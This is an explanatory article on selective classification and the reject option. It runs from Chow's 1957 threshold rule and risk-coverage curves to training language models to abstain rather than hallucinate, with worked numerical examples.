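# Selective Classification, the Reject Option and Training Language Models to Abstain

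## What it means for a model to decline to answer

In selective classification, a machine learning system answers only some of its inputs and withholds an answer on the rest, usually because it would probably get them wrong. Pattern recognition researchers call the option to withhold an answer the reject option, an older term whose theory goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. For instance, a mail-sorting machine can pass an illegible envelope to a clerk, which costs less than sending it to the wrong town.

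The same problem has returned with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often give a fluent, specific and false answer, called a hallucination, when "I don't know" would have served the user better. The problem persists in the newest systems. The best model on one test of factual recall and hallucination scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). The obvious remedy is abstention, which means declining to answer because the answer is likely to be wrong or because none exists. But a model that abstains too readily also withholds correct answers. Most of what follows is about that trade-off and who sets it.

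### Classifiers and confidence scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. In one standard exercise, the inputs are small photographs of house numbers and the classes are the ten digits. A neural network built for this task usually ends in a step called softmax, which turns the network's raw outputs into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, called class probabilities. For a smudged digit, the network might give 0.55 to "1", 0.40 to "7" and share the remaining 0.05 among the other eight digits. An ordinary classifier reports "1" and discards the probabilities.

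A reject option uses the information about confidence that an ordinary classifier discards. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) describes a selective model as a pair of functions, *f* and *g*. For each input, *f* predicts a label, and *g* returns 1 if the system should output that label or 0 if it should output "don't know". The simplest *g* returns 1 when the largest class probability (0.55 for the smudged digit) is above a cut-off.

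The largest class probability is an example of a confidence score, a number used to rank inputs by how likely the system's answer is to be correct. Other scores include the distance from an input to the nearest training example and the amount the predictions vary when the network is run a hundred times with random parts switched off. The largest class probability performs well against more elaborate scores, and Geifman and El-Yaniv count it among the best for an already trained network. Moving the cut-off changes both how many inputs the system answers and how often those answers are wrong.

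### How a language model comes to write "I don't know"

A language model also assigns probabilities to a fixed list, but the list contains tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and the answer is the string of tokens picked this way. The model has no separate function *g* and no reserved output for abstaining. It writes "I don't know" the same way it writes "1912", when those tokens are probable enough after the question.

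After the first stage of training they often aren't. That stage, pretraining, fits the model's probabilities to a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". Sentences of that form nearly always continue with a date, so a model that never met this particular birthday will tend to supply a date anyway. The same team asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for and got three confident expansions, all wrong. (One correct expansion is Production Guild of Great Britain.)

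Kalai and colleagues prove, in a stylised setting, that cleaner training text with plenty of examples of people admitting ignorance would not fix this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors and many abstentions. The result applies only to pretraining. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model that completes everything with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so the difficulty lies in abstaining on the right questions.

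Language models also differ from the digit classifier in that the probability of a string is a poor estimate of the probability that its content is true. A model may split its probability among "1912", "In 1912" and "It was 1912", which all make the same claim, and a long answer tends to be less probable than a short one simply because it contains more tokens. Getting a confidence score from a language model therefore takes more than reading off the probability of its answer.

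Abstentions vary in wording too, so evaluators have to decide which replies count. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) count "I am not sure" as an abstention, as well as pointing out a flaw in the question, but not answering the question as written without a caveat. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes a middle category of partial abstention, in which the model says that it can't answer and then guesses. The survey excludes replies that ignore or reframe the question, treating them as failures to follow instructions.

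Three further ideas recur throughout the subject.

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the condition as P(correct | *p*) = *p* for every probability *p* between 0 and 1, and describes models for which far fewer than 90% of the 0.9-probability answers are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful for abstaining. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one.

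Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that responds to requests. Developers collect requests paired with good responses, then train the model to make each response more probable after its request. If some of those responses are "I don't know", the model also becomes more likely to output that, though not necessarily after the questions it would get wrong.

Reinforcement learning needs no example responses because the model writes its own. A program or a second model gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. For short factual questions, the standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes, so admitting uncertainty gets the same reward as giving a false answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In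 Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives "I don't know" a separate reward.

### Three reasons to decline

Wen and colleagues group the reasons for declining by whether they come from the model's knowledge, the query, or a conflict with human values.

The survey's example of missing knowledge is the question "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" Schlingensief was a German film and theatre director, and the survey classes him as a long-tail entity, meaning one that appears in few texts. The survey also includes hard problems in this category, such as a multi-step calculation about a spotted star and its orbiting planet. A model may have been trained on all the relevant physics and still be likely to make a mistake. In both cases an answer exists, and a stronger model, or the same model with a search engine or a calculator, might find it.

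Other questions have no answer, or can't be answered from what the user supplied. A user who asks "What causes the symptoms?" hasn't described the symptoms. No person or model could know the answer to "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" A question about how many stamps the USSR produced in 1938 becomes unanswerable when the model has to rely on a page that doesn't contain the figure. Questions can also have a false premise, such as one that asks who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. A more capable model couldn't answer these questions either, though it might be better at noticing what is wrong with them. The most useful reply often points out the problem or asks for the missing detail, and Wen and colleagues urge designers to treat abstention as a step towards getting more information.

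These two groups are hard to separate in practice. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) classifies the question "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" under the limits of the model's knowledge, although the title is invented and the question has no answer. This is defensible because neither a nonexistent novel nor a real one missing from the training text leaves any trace in the model. *PhantomBench* (2026) supports this with experiments in which models' behavior on non-existent concepts reliably predicts their behavior on rare real ones. The two cases still call for different replies, since "I don't know who wrote it" implies that the book exists.

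The reason to decline a harmful request is what the user might do with the answer, not the chance that the answer is wrong. Itai and colleagues give the example of a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, which a model may be able to write correctly. Wen and colleagues also call declining such a request abstention. This reference calls it a safety refusal, and covers only questions beyond the model's knowledge and questions without an answer. Developers often test safety refusals and abstention separately. In a system card (the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes with it), Anthropic covers requests that break its rules in one chapter and factual questions and false premises in another, under honesty.

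Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are less distinct inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of six models on 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable twin of each. The shift from "answer" to "decline" pointed in a similar direction for both reasons, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean identical directions). A simple detector trained only on safety refusals identified the knowledge cases with 80 to 86% accuracy. A detector trained on the knowledge cases was only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Signals specific to each reason emerged mainly in the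 later layers.

Itai and colleagues got a compatible result by adding a direction computed from one reason for declining to the activations of a small model, Qwen3-4B. This also changed the model's tendency to decline for the other reasons. Both studies used fairly small models, and Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models already behaved as intended, so the overlap may be less clear in ordinary use. Still, it gives some reason to expect that training a model to refuse harmful requests will affect how often it says "I don't know".

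*Know Your Limits* also gives a formula for combining the reasons. It assigns each case three numbers between 0 and 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. If any number is 0, the system abstains fully, and if all are 1, it answers. In all other cases, the result depends on a function *M*, which the survey leaves to the system's designer. For example, a harmless question might score 1 for answerability and human values but 0.6 for confidence. The system would answer if the designer required at least 0.5 on every number, but abstain if the designer required 0.75.

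### Correct, wrong, abstained

A model that may abstain will answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain. SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, records all three outcomes, which OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted".

Most tests report accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A wrong answer and an abstention both add nothing to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much this can hide by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA:

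| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it would give 750 false answers for every thousand such questions, against 260 from the other model. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so we can't tell from the table how much of o4-mini's small lead came from lucky guesses. Accuracy scoring still encourages guessing, because a guess can only help. A model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has none.

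Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's ranking of outcomes, which puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, which they stress depends on the use. For example, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up the load limit of a lift.

Three outcomes are too few to judge whether an abstention was a good one, so Wen and colleagues split the questions by whether the model should have answered them. A wrong answer where the model should have abstained is a missed abstention. Abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly is a needless refusal, or over-refusal. Needless refusals are hard to count because an abstention doesn't reveal what the model would otherwise have written. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* evaluates short questions under two settings, one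 that permits abstention and one that forces an answer, and comparing the two can expose needless refusals.

### Ten questions

To make the later arguments easier to check, suppose a model faces ten questions, each with a correct answer, and has the following chances of getting them right.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

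Question 1 might ask for a capital city and question 10 for the year a minor official took office. A 0.95 chance of getting question 1 right means that, over a large batch of similar questions, the model answers 95 in every 100 correctly. This is different from asking one question repeatedly. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that gives a chatbot the same simple arithmetic problem a hundred times, and the chatbot usually, but not always, gets it right. Repetition measures consistency, and a model that has learned a false date may give that date every time.

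For now, we assume that the model's confidence scores exactly equal these chances, so it is calibrated and ranks the ten questions in the right order. Real models do both imperfectly.

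## The rule for when declining beats guessing

In 1957, C. K. Chow of Burroughs, an American maker of business machines, studied how a machine should read printed characters. Worn type and noise in the reading device can make an 8 look much like a 3. A clerk can read by eye whatever the machine rejects, but the clerk's time costs money.

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the choice between declining and guessing as a problem in statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The designer assigns each possible outcome a loss that measures its consequences, and the best machine has the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered fixing the share of characters that the machine rejects and then making errors as rare as possible. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added a general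 relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Chow's rule is to reject an input if the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold, which is set by the losses.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a system has probability *p* of answering a question correctly. Let C be the payoff for a correct answer, W the payoff for a wrong one and A the payoff for abstaining. Abstaining pays A for certain. Answering pays C with probability *p* and W with probability 1 − *p*, so answering is better on average when

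*p*C + (1 − *p*)W > A.

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(C − W) > A − W. A correct answer pays more than a wrong one, so C − W is positive and we can divide by it:

*p* > (A − W) / (C − W).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold, *t*. No other rule can have a higher expected total, because the total is a sum over questions and this rule makes the better choice on each one. If *p* equals *t*, answering and declining have the same expected value, and the system can do either.

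If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty, the formula becomes *t* = L/(1+L), or equivalently L = *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Error penalty L | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering threshold *t* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The expected score from answering also simplifies to (1 + L)(*p* − *t*), which shows how many points a bad decision loses. With L = 3 and *t* = 0.75, answering with a 0.70 chance of being right loses only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points on average, whereas answering with a 0.10 chance loses 2.6.

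Early papers on pattern recognition counted losses instead of points. Highleyman (1962) gives a correct decision a loss of zero and requires the loss for a rejection to be greater than zero but less than the loss for an error. If an error has a loss of 4 and a rejection has a loss of 1, the formula gives *t* = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, the same as L = 3. If rejections had a greater loss than errors, the machine should never reject anything.

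Whether abstaining helps also depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes/no question, the more likely answer always has at least a 0.5 chance of being right, so a calibrated system never gains by abstaining unless L is above 1. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, accordingly consider only thresholds of 0.5 or more when there are two classes. When a question asks for a birthday, even the most likely answer can have less than a 0.5 chance of being right.

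### Scoring the ten questions

The rule gives these results on the ten questions introduced earlier, whose chances of a correct answer run from 0.95 down to 0.10:

| L | *t* | Questions answered | Expected right | Expected wrong | Expected score | Score for answering all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.85 | 4.15 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 4.80 | 1.20 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | −6.6 |

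L = 0 is ordinary accuracy scoring, so the model should guess even on question 10. At L = 1 it should stop after question 6, and at L = 3 after question 4. The model's knowledge is the same in all three rows. Answering six questions at L = 3 would lower its expected score from 2.0 points to 1.2, and answering only four at L = 1 would lower it from 3.6 to 3.0.

An abstention scores 0, so it loses one point when the model would have answered correctly and saves L points when it would have answered wrongly. At L = 3, the six abstentions give up 2.35 correct answers on average and avoid 3.65 wrong ones, so they lose 2.35 points and save 10.95. The difference of 8.6 is the gap between 2.0 and −6.6.

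So even a perfectly calibrated model that follows the best possible rule withholds 2.35 of the 5.85 correct answers it could have given, or 40%. To tell whether a model abstains too much, we need to know L and how many errors its abstentions prevented, as well as how many correct answers they withheld.

Some scoring schemes reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *a*, the general formula gives a threshold of (*a* − 0)/(1 − 0) = *a*. Awarding *t* for an abstention therefore leads to the same decisions as an error penalty of L. To convert the penalty scheme into the reward scheme, add L to every score and divide by 1 + L, which turns 1, 0 and −L into 1, *t* and 0 without changing which choice is best. With 0.75 points for each abstention, the model that answers four questions expects 3.5 + 4.5 = 8.0 points, against 5.85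 for answering all ten. The gap is 2.15 instead of 8.6 because the conversion divides every score by 4. Developers can use either form as a training reward.

Chow's relation between errors and rejections follows from the same reasoning. Raising the threshold slightly above *t* drops the questions with almost exactly a *t* chance of being right. Each had a 1 − *t* chance of being wrong, so dropping it lowers the expected number of errors by 1 − *t*. Adding up these small steps gives the error rate from the reject rates alone, without checking any answers, though the result is only as accurate as the probabilities. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 drops questions 5 and 6, which had chances of 0.30 and 0.40 of being wrong, and expected errors fall from 1.20 to 0.50.

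Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how often a system should reject. For every rejected input, the system's answer would have had more than a 1 − *t* chance of being wrong, so the share of rejected inputs can't exceed the error rate without rejection divided by 1 − *t*. If a calibrated model would get 5% of its questions wrong by answering all of them, then at L = 3 it should abstain on at most 0.05/0.25 = 20% of them. If it abstains on half, it is underestimating its chances of being right or abstaining for some other reason.

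### When the probabilities are wrong

The derivation assumed that *p* was known, but a real classifier has to estimate it from examples. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the probabilities are impossible to know exactly in practice. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) treats the optimal rule as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

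Some estimation errors are harmless, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it doesn't matter whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Consistent errors are also easy to correct. If a model reports 0.85 whenever its true chance of being right is 0.75, and still ranks its questions correctly by that chance, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 restores the correct decisions.

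*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that errors in a model's confidence are more serious when they differ between classes. Suppose a model is overconfident about dates and underconfident about place names. It reports 0.80 for a date with a true chance of 0.70, and 0.70 for a place name with a true chance of 0.80. At L = 3, it should decline the date and answer the place name. A cut-off of 0.75 does the reverse, and no other single cut-off works, because any that is low enough to answer the place name also answers the date. Using 0.85 for dates and 0.65 for place names gets both right.

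Fumera and colleagues therefore propose a separate threshold for each class. They prove that for any reject rate, some set of per-class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This follows almost immediately, since setting all the thresholds equal gives Chow's rule. More importantly, they claim that the single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimates contain significant errors, and they support this with an example like the one above and a general proof in a separate report.

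Fumera and colleagues also tested per-class thresholds on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each pixel by the known pixels most similar to it, and a small neural network sorted 5,820 pixels into sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. With up to 20% of pixels rejected, per-class thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold for both classifiers. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can fit the quirks of a data set better than one can, so some of this advantage might disappear on new images.

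Chow's rule also assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes. The class probabilities add up to 1 for any input, so a digit classifier might label a coffee stain on a form as an 8 with high confidence. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* adds a separate option, "OUT", for such inputs. Language models face a similar problem when asked who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. The true chance of naming the right author is 0, but a score that only compares candidate authors may still be high.

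### When some errors are worse than others

So far, all errors have counted as equally bad. Tortorella's *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (2000) considers cases such as medical diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that she is healthy is usually much worse than telling a healthy patient that she is ill. Its rule uses two cut-offs on a score for how likely the disease is. The system answers "healthy" below the lower cut-off and "ill" above the upper one, and rejects the cases in between.

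Tortorella tried seven sets of costs on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes, using data on 768 women, of whom 268 had the disease. Rejecting a case always cost 12.5, and it was worthwhile in only three of the seven settings. In one of the other four, a missed case cost 50 and a false alarm 25, while a correct diagnosis earned 50 for an ill patient and 25 for a healthy one. The hardest patient to diagnose in that setting has a one-third chance of diabetes. Even for her, either diagnosis has an average cost of zero, which is better than rejecting her case at a cost of 12.5.

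Doubling both error costs made rejection worthwhile, but only for scores between 0.20 and 0.25. At eight times the original error costs, the range widened to 0.10–0.90, and the system declined to classify 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without it. This improved the average payoff from −40.0 to −26.1. The test set had fewer than 154 women, so these figures are rough.

Costs can also vary between questions, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input. Suppose expanding an acronym wrongly has L = 1 and giving the wrong load limit for a lift has L = 99. A model with 0.90 confidence in both answers should expand the acronym and decline to give the load limit.

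When some errors are worse than others, the most likely answer isn't always the best one. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give a general rule: choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, and abstain if that loss is higher than the loss for abstaining. Suppose a lift's limit is 1,000 kg with probability 0.55 and 600 kg with probability 0.45. The loss is 100 for overstating the limit, 4 for understating it and 3 for abstaining. Answering "1,000 kg" has an expected loss of 0.45 × 100 = 45, and answering "600 kg" has an expected loss of 0.55 × 4 = 2.2. Since 2.2 is less than 3, the system should answer "600 kg", even though that answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

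### When nobody can state the costs

The formula needs a number for L, and there may be no good way to get one. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may be measured in different units. A hospital might measure a wrong diagnosis in harm to patients and a rejected case in doctors' hours, and it would need a way to convert one into the other to calculate a threshold. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener raised a similar objection in 2010.

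The cost of a rejection may also depend on how many inputs are rejected. Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same cost, but a clerk can handle the first rejected envelope of the morning in a few seconds, while the ten-thousandth may sit in a queue until the next day. Fumera and colleagues write that users of pattern recognition systems usually want the highest accuracy they can get with a reject rate below some maximum. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* similarly limits two reject rates instead of requiring costs as input.

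Still, anyone who sets a threshold on probabilities implicitly chooses L. If the hospital sends every diagnosis with less than 0.9 confidence to a specialist, it acts as though, compared with a referral, a wrong diagnosis loses nine times as much as a correct one gains. It may never have considered whether nine is the right number. With language models, another question is whether the developer, the user or the author of a test should choose L.

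### Learning the rule from examples

Chow assumed that the designer knew the probabilities, but in practice designers have a finite set of labelled examples. The simplest approach, called a plug-in rule, is to estimate the probabilities from the examples and apply the threshold as though the estimates were exact. In 2006 Radu Herbei and Marten Wegkamp analysed how much worse this is than Chow's rule when there are two classes. The gap depends on how good the estimates are and on how many inputs have probabilities close to a cut-off, where a small error in the estimate can change the decision. When such inputs are rare, the gap can shrink much faster as the data grow.

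Since only the side of the threshold matters, a designer could instead learn the boundaries between answering and rejecting directly. In principle, they could try many classifiers with a reject option and keep the one with the lowest total loss on the examples. This is usually too hard to compute because each example's loss jumps between fixed values instead of changing smoothly, so small adjustments to the classifier don't show which direction would lower the loss.

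Peter Bartlett and Wegkamp found a way around this in 2008 by changing the hinge loss, the function that support vector machines minimise in training. These classifiers give each input a number *f*, positive for one class and negative for the other. Let *z* equal *f* if the true class is positive and −*f* if it is negative, so *z* is positive when the classifier is correct. The ordinary hinge loss is 1 − *z* when *z* is below 1, and 0 otherwise. Bartlett and Wegkamp made it steeper when *z* is below 0. There, with their rejection cost converted to an error penalty L, the loss is 1 − L*z*.

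If an input has probability *p* of being positive, moving *f* from 0 to 1 reduces the loss by 1 when the input is positive and increases it by L when it is negative. The average change is L(1 − *p*) − *p*, which is a reduction exactly when *p* is above L/(1+L). Moving *f* from 0 to −1 reduces the average loss under the same condition for the negative class, and if neither move reduces it, the best value of *f* is 0. The system treats values near 0 as rejections, so minimising the loss reproduces Chow's rule. For L of at least 1, the loss is also convex, so any local minimum an optimiser finds is a global minimum.

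This had been difficult in earlier work on support vector machines. Roli (2002), in *Support Vector Machines with Embedded Reject Option*, objected to applying a cut-off to a trained machine's outputs and developed a machine that learns its rejection region during training. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) criticises that design because its optimisation problem isn't convex and is hard to solve efficiently. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, modify the hinge loss to estimate probabilities only near the thresholds. They prove that, for suitable machines, performance approaches that of Chow's rule as the amount of data grows, whatever the input distribution.

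In all these methods, the function that classifies an input also determines whether to reject it. In 2016, Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri proposed learning a classifier and a separate rejector together, because a simple classifier's score may be a poor indicator of where it makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier separates two letters with a straight line through the data, and its score is the distance from the line. If the scanner smudges characters near the right-hand edge of the page, some of them may fall far from the line and get high scores. No cut-off on the score can reject these without also rejecting clean characters closer to the line. A separate rejector could learn to reject characters from that edge.

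The second function also has to be learned from the same limited examples, and the guarantees that Cortes and colleagues prove weaken as the set of possible rejectors grows more complex.

Franc and colleagues' results show that this argument is compatible with Chow's, which needs only a single threshold. For any fixed classifier, even a poor one, the best policy is still to reject inputs above a certain level of risk. This risk is the true expected loss from that classifier's answer to that input, which may be quite different from the classifier's score. Franc and colleagues also show that the system doesn't need to know the exact risk, only a score that ranks inputs in the same order.

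## Trading coverage against error

A designer who can't put a number on the error penalty can still measure what each possible threshold does, and then choose. This takes two measurements. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the questions that it answers:

coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

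Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, express coverage and selective risk using a selection function *g*, which is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is E[*g*], the average of *g* over all inputs. Selective risk is E[ℓ*g*]/E[*g*], where the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose the model answers the ten example questions in order of confidence, starting with question 1:

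| Coverage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong answers | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.75 | 2.45 | 3.25 | 4.15 |
| Selective risk | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.306 | 0.361 | 0.415 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the bottom row against the top one. At full coverage the selective risk is 0.415. Abstaining on the four hardest questions lowers coverage to 0.6 and the risk to 0.20. Abstaining on two more lowers the risk only to 0.125, because the model was fairly likely to get those two right. The curve never reaches zero, since even question 1 has a 0.05 chance of a wrong answer.

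### Choosing without a price

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, built their theory on this curve and left out costs. One reason was the familiar complaint that in many applications nobody can specify the cost of a rejection. They also argued that the right criterion depends on the application. A theorem about one cost formula helps only people who use that formula, but once we know which combinations of risk and coverage are possible, we can apply any criterion.

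Two criteria don't require the designer to set a penalty for abstaining, and both are credited to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. The designer can set a maximum selective risk and have the system answer as many questions as possible within it, which suits a factory or clinic with an error rate it must meet. Or the designer can set a minimum coverage and make selective risk as low as possible, which suits a system that passes rejected cases to a few experts.

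Suppose the designer allows a selective risk of at most 0.15 on the ten questions. Answering four questions gives a risk of 0.125 and answering five gives 0.16, so the model can answer four and use the remaining error allowance by answering question 5 two times in three. The expected number of wrong answers is then 0.7 out of 4.67, which gives a selective risk of 0.15, and coverage rises from 0.40 to 0.467.

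Franc and colleagues prove that the optimal strategy has the same form under the cost model, a risk limit or a coverage limit. The system gives the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is above a cut-off. If the loss is exactly at the cut-off, the system chooses at random whether to answer, with a set probability. Only the cut-off and this probability depend on the designer's criterion. Ties are rare when confidence varies smoothly, so the random choice usually doesn't matter.

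The cut-off can be higher than the risk limit because the limit applies to the average over all answers, and easy questions pull that average down. In the example, the limit is 0.15, but the model sometimes answers question 5, which it gets wrong with probability 0.30. In Franc and colleagues' formula, the cut-off is the risk limit plus an amount that depends on how many easy inputs there are.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the end of the curve where the system never makes a mistake. They assumed that some rule in a known set labels every input correctly. Their strategy finds every rule in the set that fits the training examples and answers only when those rules all agree. Suppose the true rule is a cut-off on a character's width, and the training examples include a "1" that is 3 units wide and a "7" that is 5 units wide. Every cut-off between 3 and 5 fits, so the system labels a character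 2 units wide and rejects one 4 units wide. They proved that no other strategy with zero error answers more inputs.

If the set of rules is finite, the share of inputs that this strategy rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples. Infinite sets have no such guarantee in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case with linear classifiers in which any system that must never err has to reject every input. Their assumption also rules out real noise, such as a smudge that could be either digit. The ten questions all have that kind of uncertainty, so a model that had to avoid all errors would answer none of them.

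### How a price picks a point on the curve

Someone who does have an error penalty can use it to find the best point on the curve. Let *e* be the number of wrong answers per question asked, which equals coverage times selective risk. The number of right answers per question is coverage − *e*. With 1 point for a right answer and −L for a wrong one, the score per question asked is

coverage − *e* − L*e* = coverage − (1 + L)*e*.

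Coverage rises as the model answers the next most confident questions. Each extra answer adds 1 to the first term of the score and subtracts 1 + L if it is wrong. Answering therefore raises the expected score as long as the chance of a wrong answer is below 1/(1 + L). The expected score is highest where the next answer would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + L), which is 1 − *t*.

At L = 3 this probability is 0.25. Question 4 has a 0.20 chance of a wrong answer and question 5 has 0.30, so the model should stop at a coverage of 0.4, as Chow's rule also requires. Its selective risk there is 0.125, half the 0.25 threshold, so requiring 75% confidence doesn't mean that 25% of the answers will be wrong.

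The same argument can be made on a graph of *e* against coverage, where all the points with a given score lie on a straight line with slope 1/(1 + L). The best point is where the highest-scoring line touches the curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener draw these lines on the risk-coverage graph, where they are curved. Their example penalizes a rejection 0.3 times as much as an error, which converts to L = 7/3 and *t* = 0.7. With that penalty, coverages of 0.4 and 0.5 both score 0.233 per question, because the chance of answering question 5 correctly is exactly 0.70.

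L = 7/3 is therefore also the penalty implied by the risk limit of 0.15, which led the model to answer question 5 two times in three. Franc and Prusa's *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* gives an explicit relation between a rejection cost and a target risk. A designer who sets a risk limit instead of a penalty has still implicitly chosen a penalty, and could calculate it.

But the penalty implied by a risk limit depends on the set of questions. Suppose we add twenty trivial questions, which the model always gets right, to the original ten. Answering all thirty gives 4.15 expected errors and a selective risk of 0.138, which is within the limit of 0.15, so the model may now answer question 10, which it gets wrong nine times in ten. With a fixed penalty of L = 3, it would still answer only the first four of the original questions, because the trivial questions don't change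 the penalty for a wrong answer.

A coverage requirement has the opposite weakness, since it can force the model to answer questions it often gets wrong. If the model faces only questions 5 to 10 and must answer half of them, it will answer questions 5, 6 and 7 and get 42% of them wrong on average. With L = 3 instead of a coverage requirement, it would answer none of the six. The three formulations are equivalent for one known mix of questions, but a designer who expects the mix to change has to choose among them.

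Chow's 1970 relation between errors and rejections gives the slope of *e* against coverage. Since coverage is 1 minus the reject rate, *e* rises with coverage at the rate 1 − *t*, or 1/(1 + L). A designer can use this relation to predict the curve from the model's own probabilities, but only if they are calibrated.

### Why the curve depends on ranking

With the correct answers available, we can measure the curve directly, and calibration does not affect it. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the questions, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the curve unchanged.

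Suppose the model reports the square of its true chance of being right, so that 0.95 becomes 0.90, 0.90 becomes 0.81 and 0.85 becomes 0.72. These confidences are badly calibrated, but they rank the questions in the same order, so selective risk is still 0.20 at coverage 0.6 and 0.125 at coverage 0.4. However, only two of them exceed Chow's threshold of 0.75 at L = 3, so applying that threshold lowers the model's expected score from 2.0 to 1.4.

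A model that reports 0.585 for every question has the opposite problem. Its curve is flat at 0.415, so abstaining doesn't reduce its error rate.

Moving the cut-off from 0.75 to about 0.56 corrects for the squared scores, and a modest set of labelled examples can be enough to find the right cut-off. Fixing a bad ranking requires a better confidence score or a better model.

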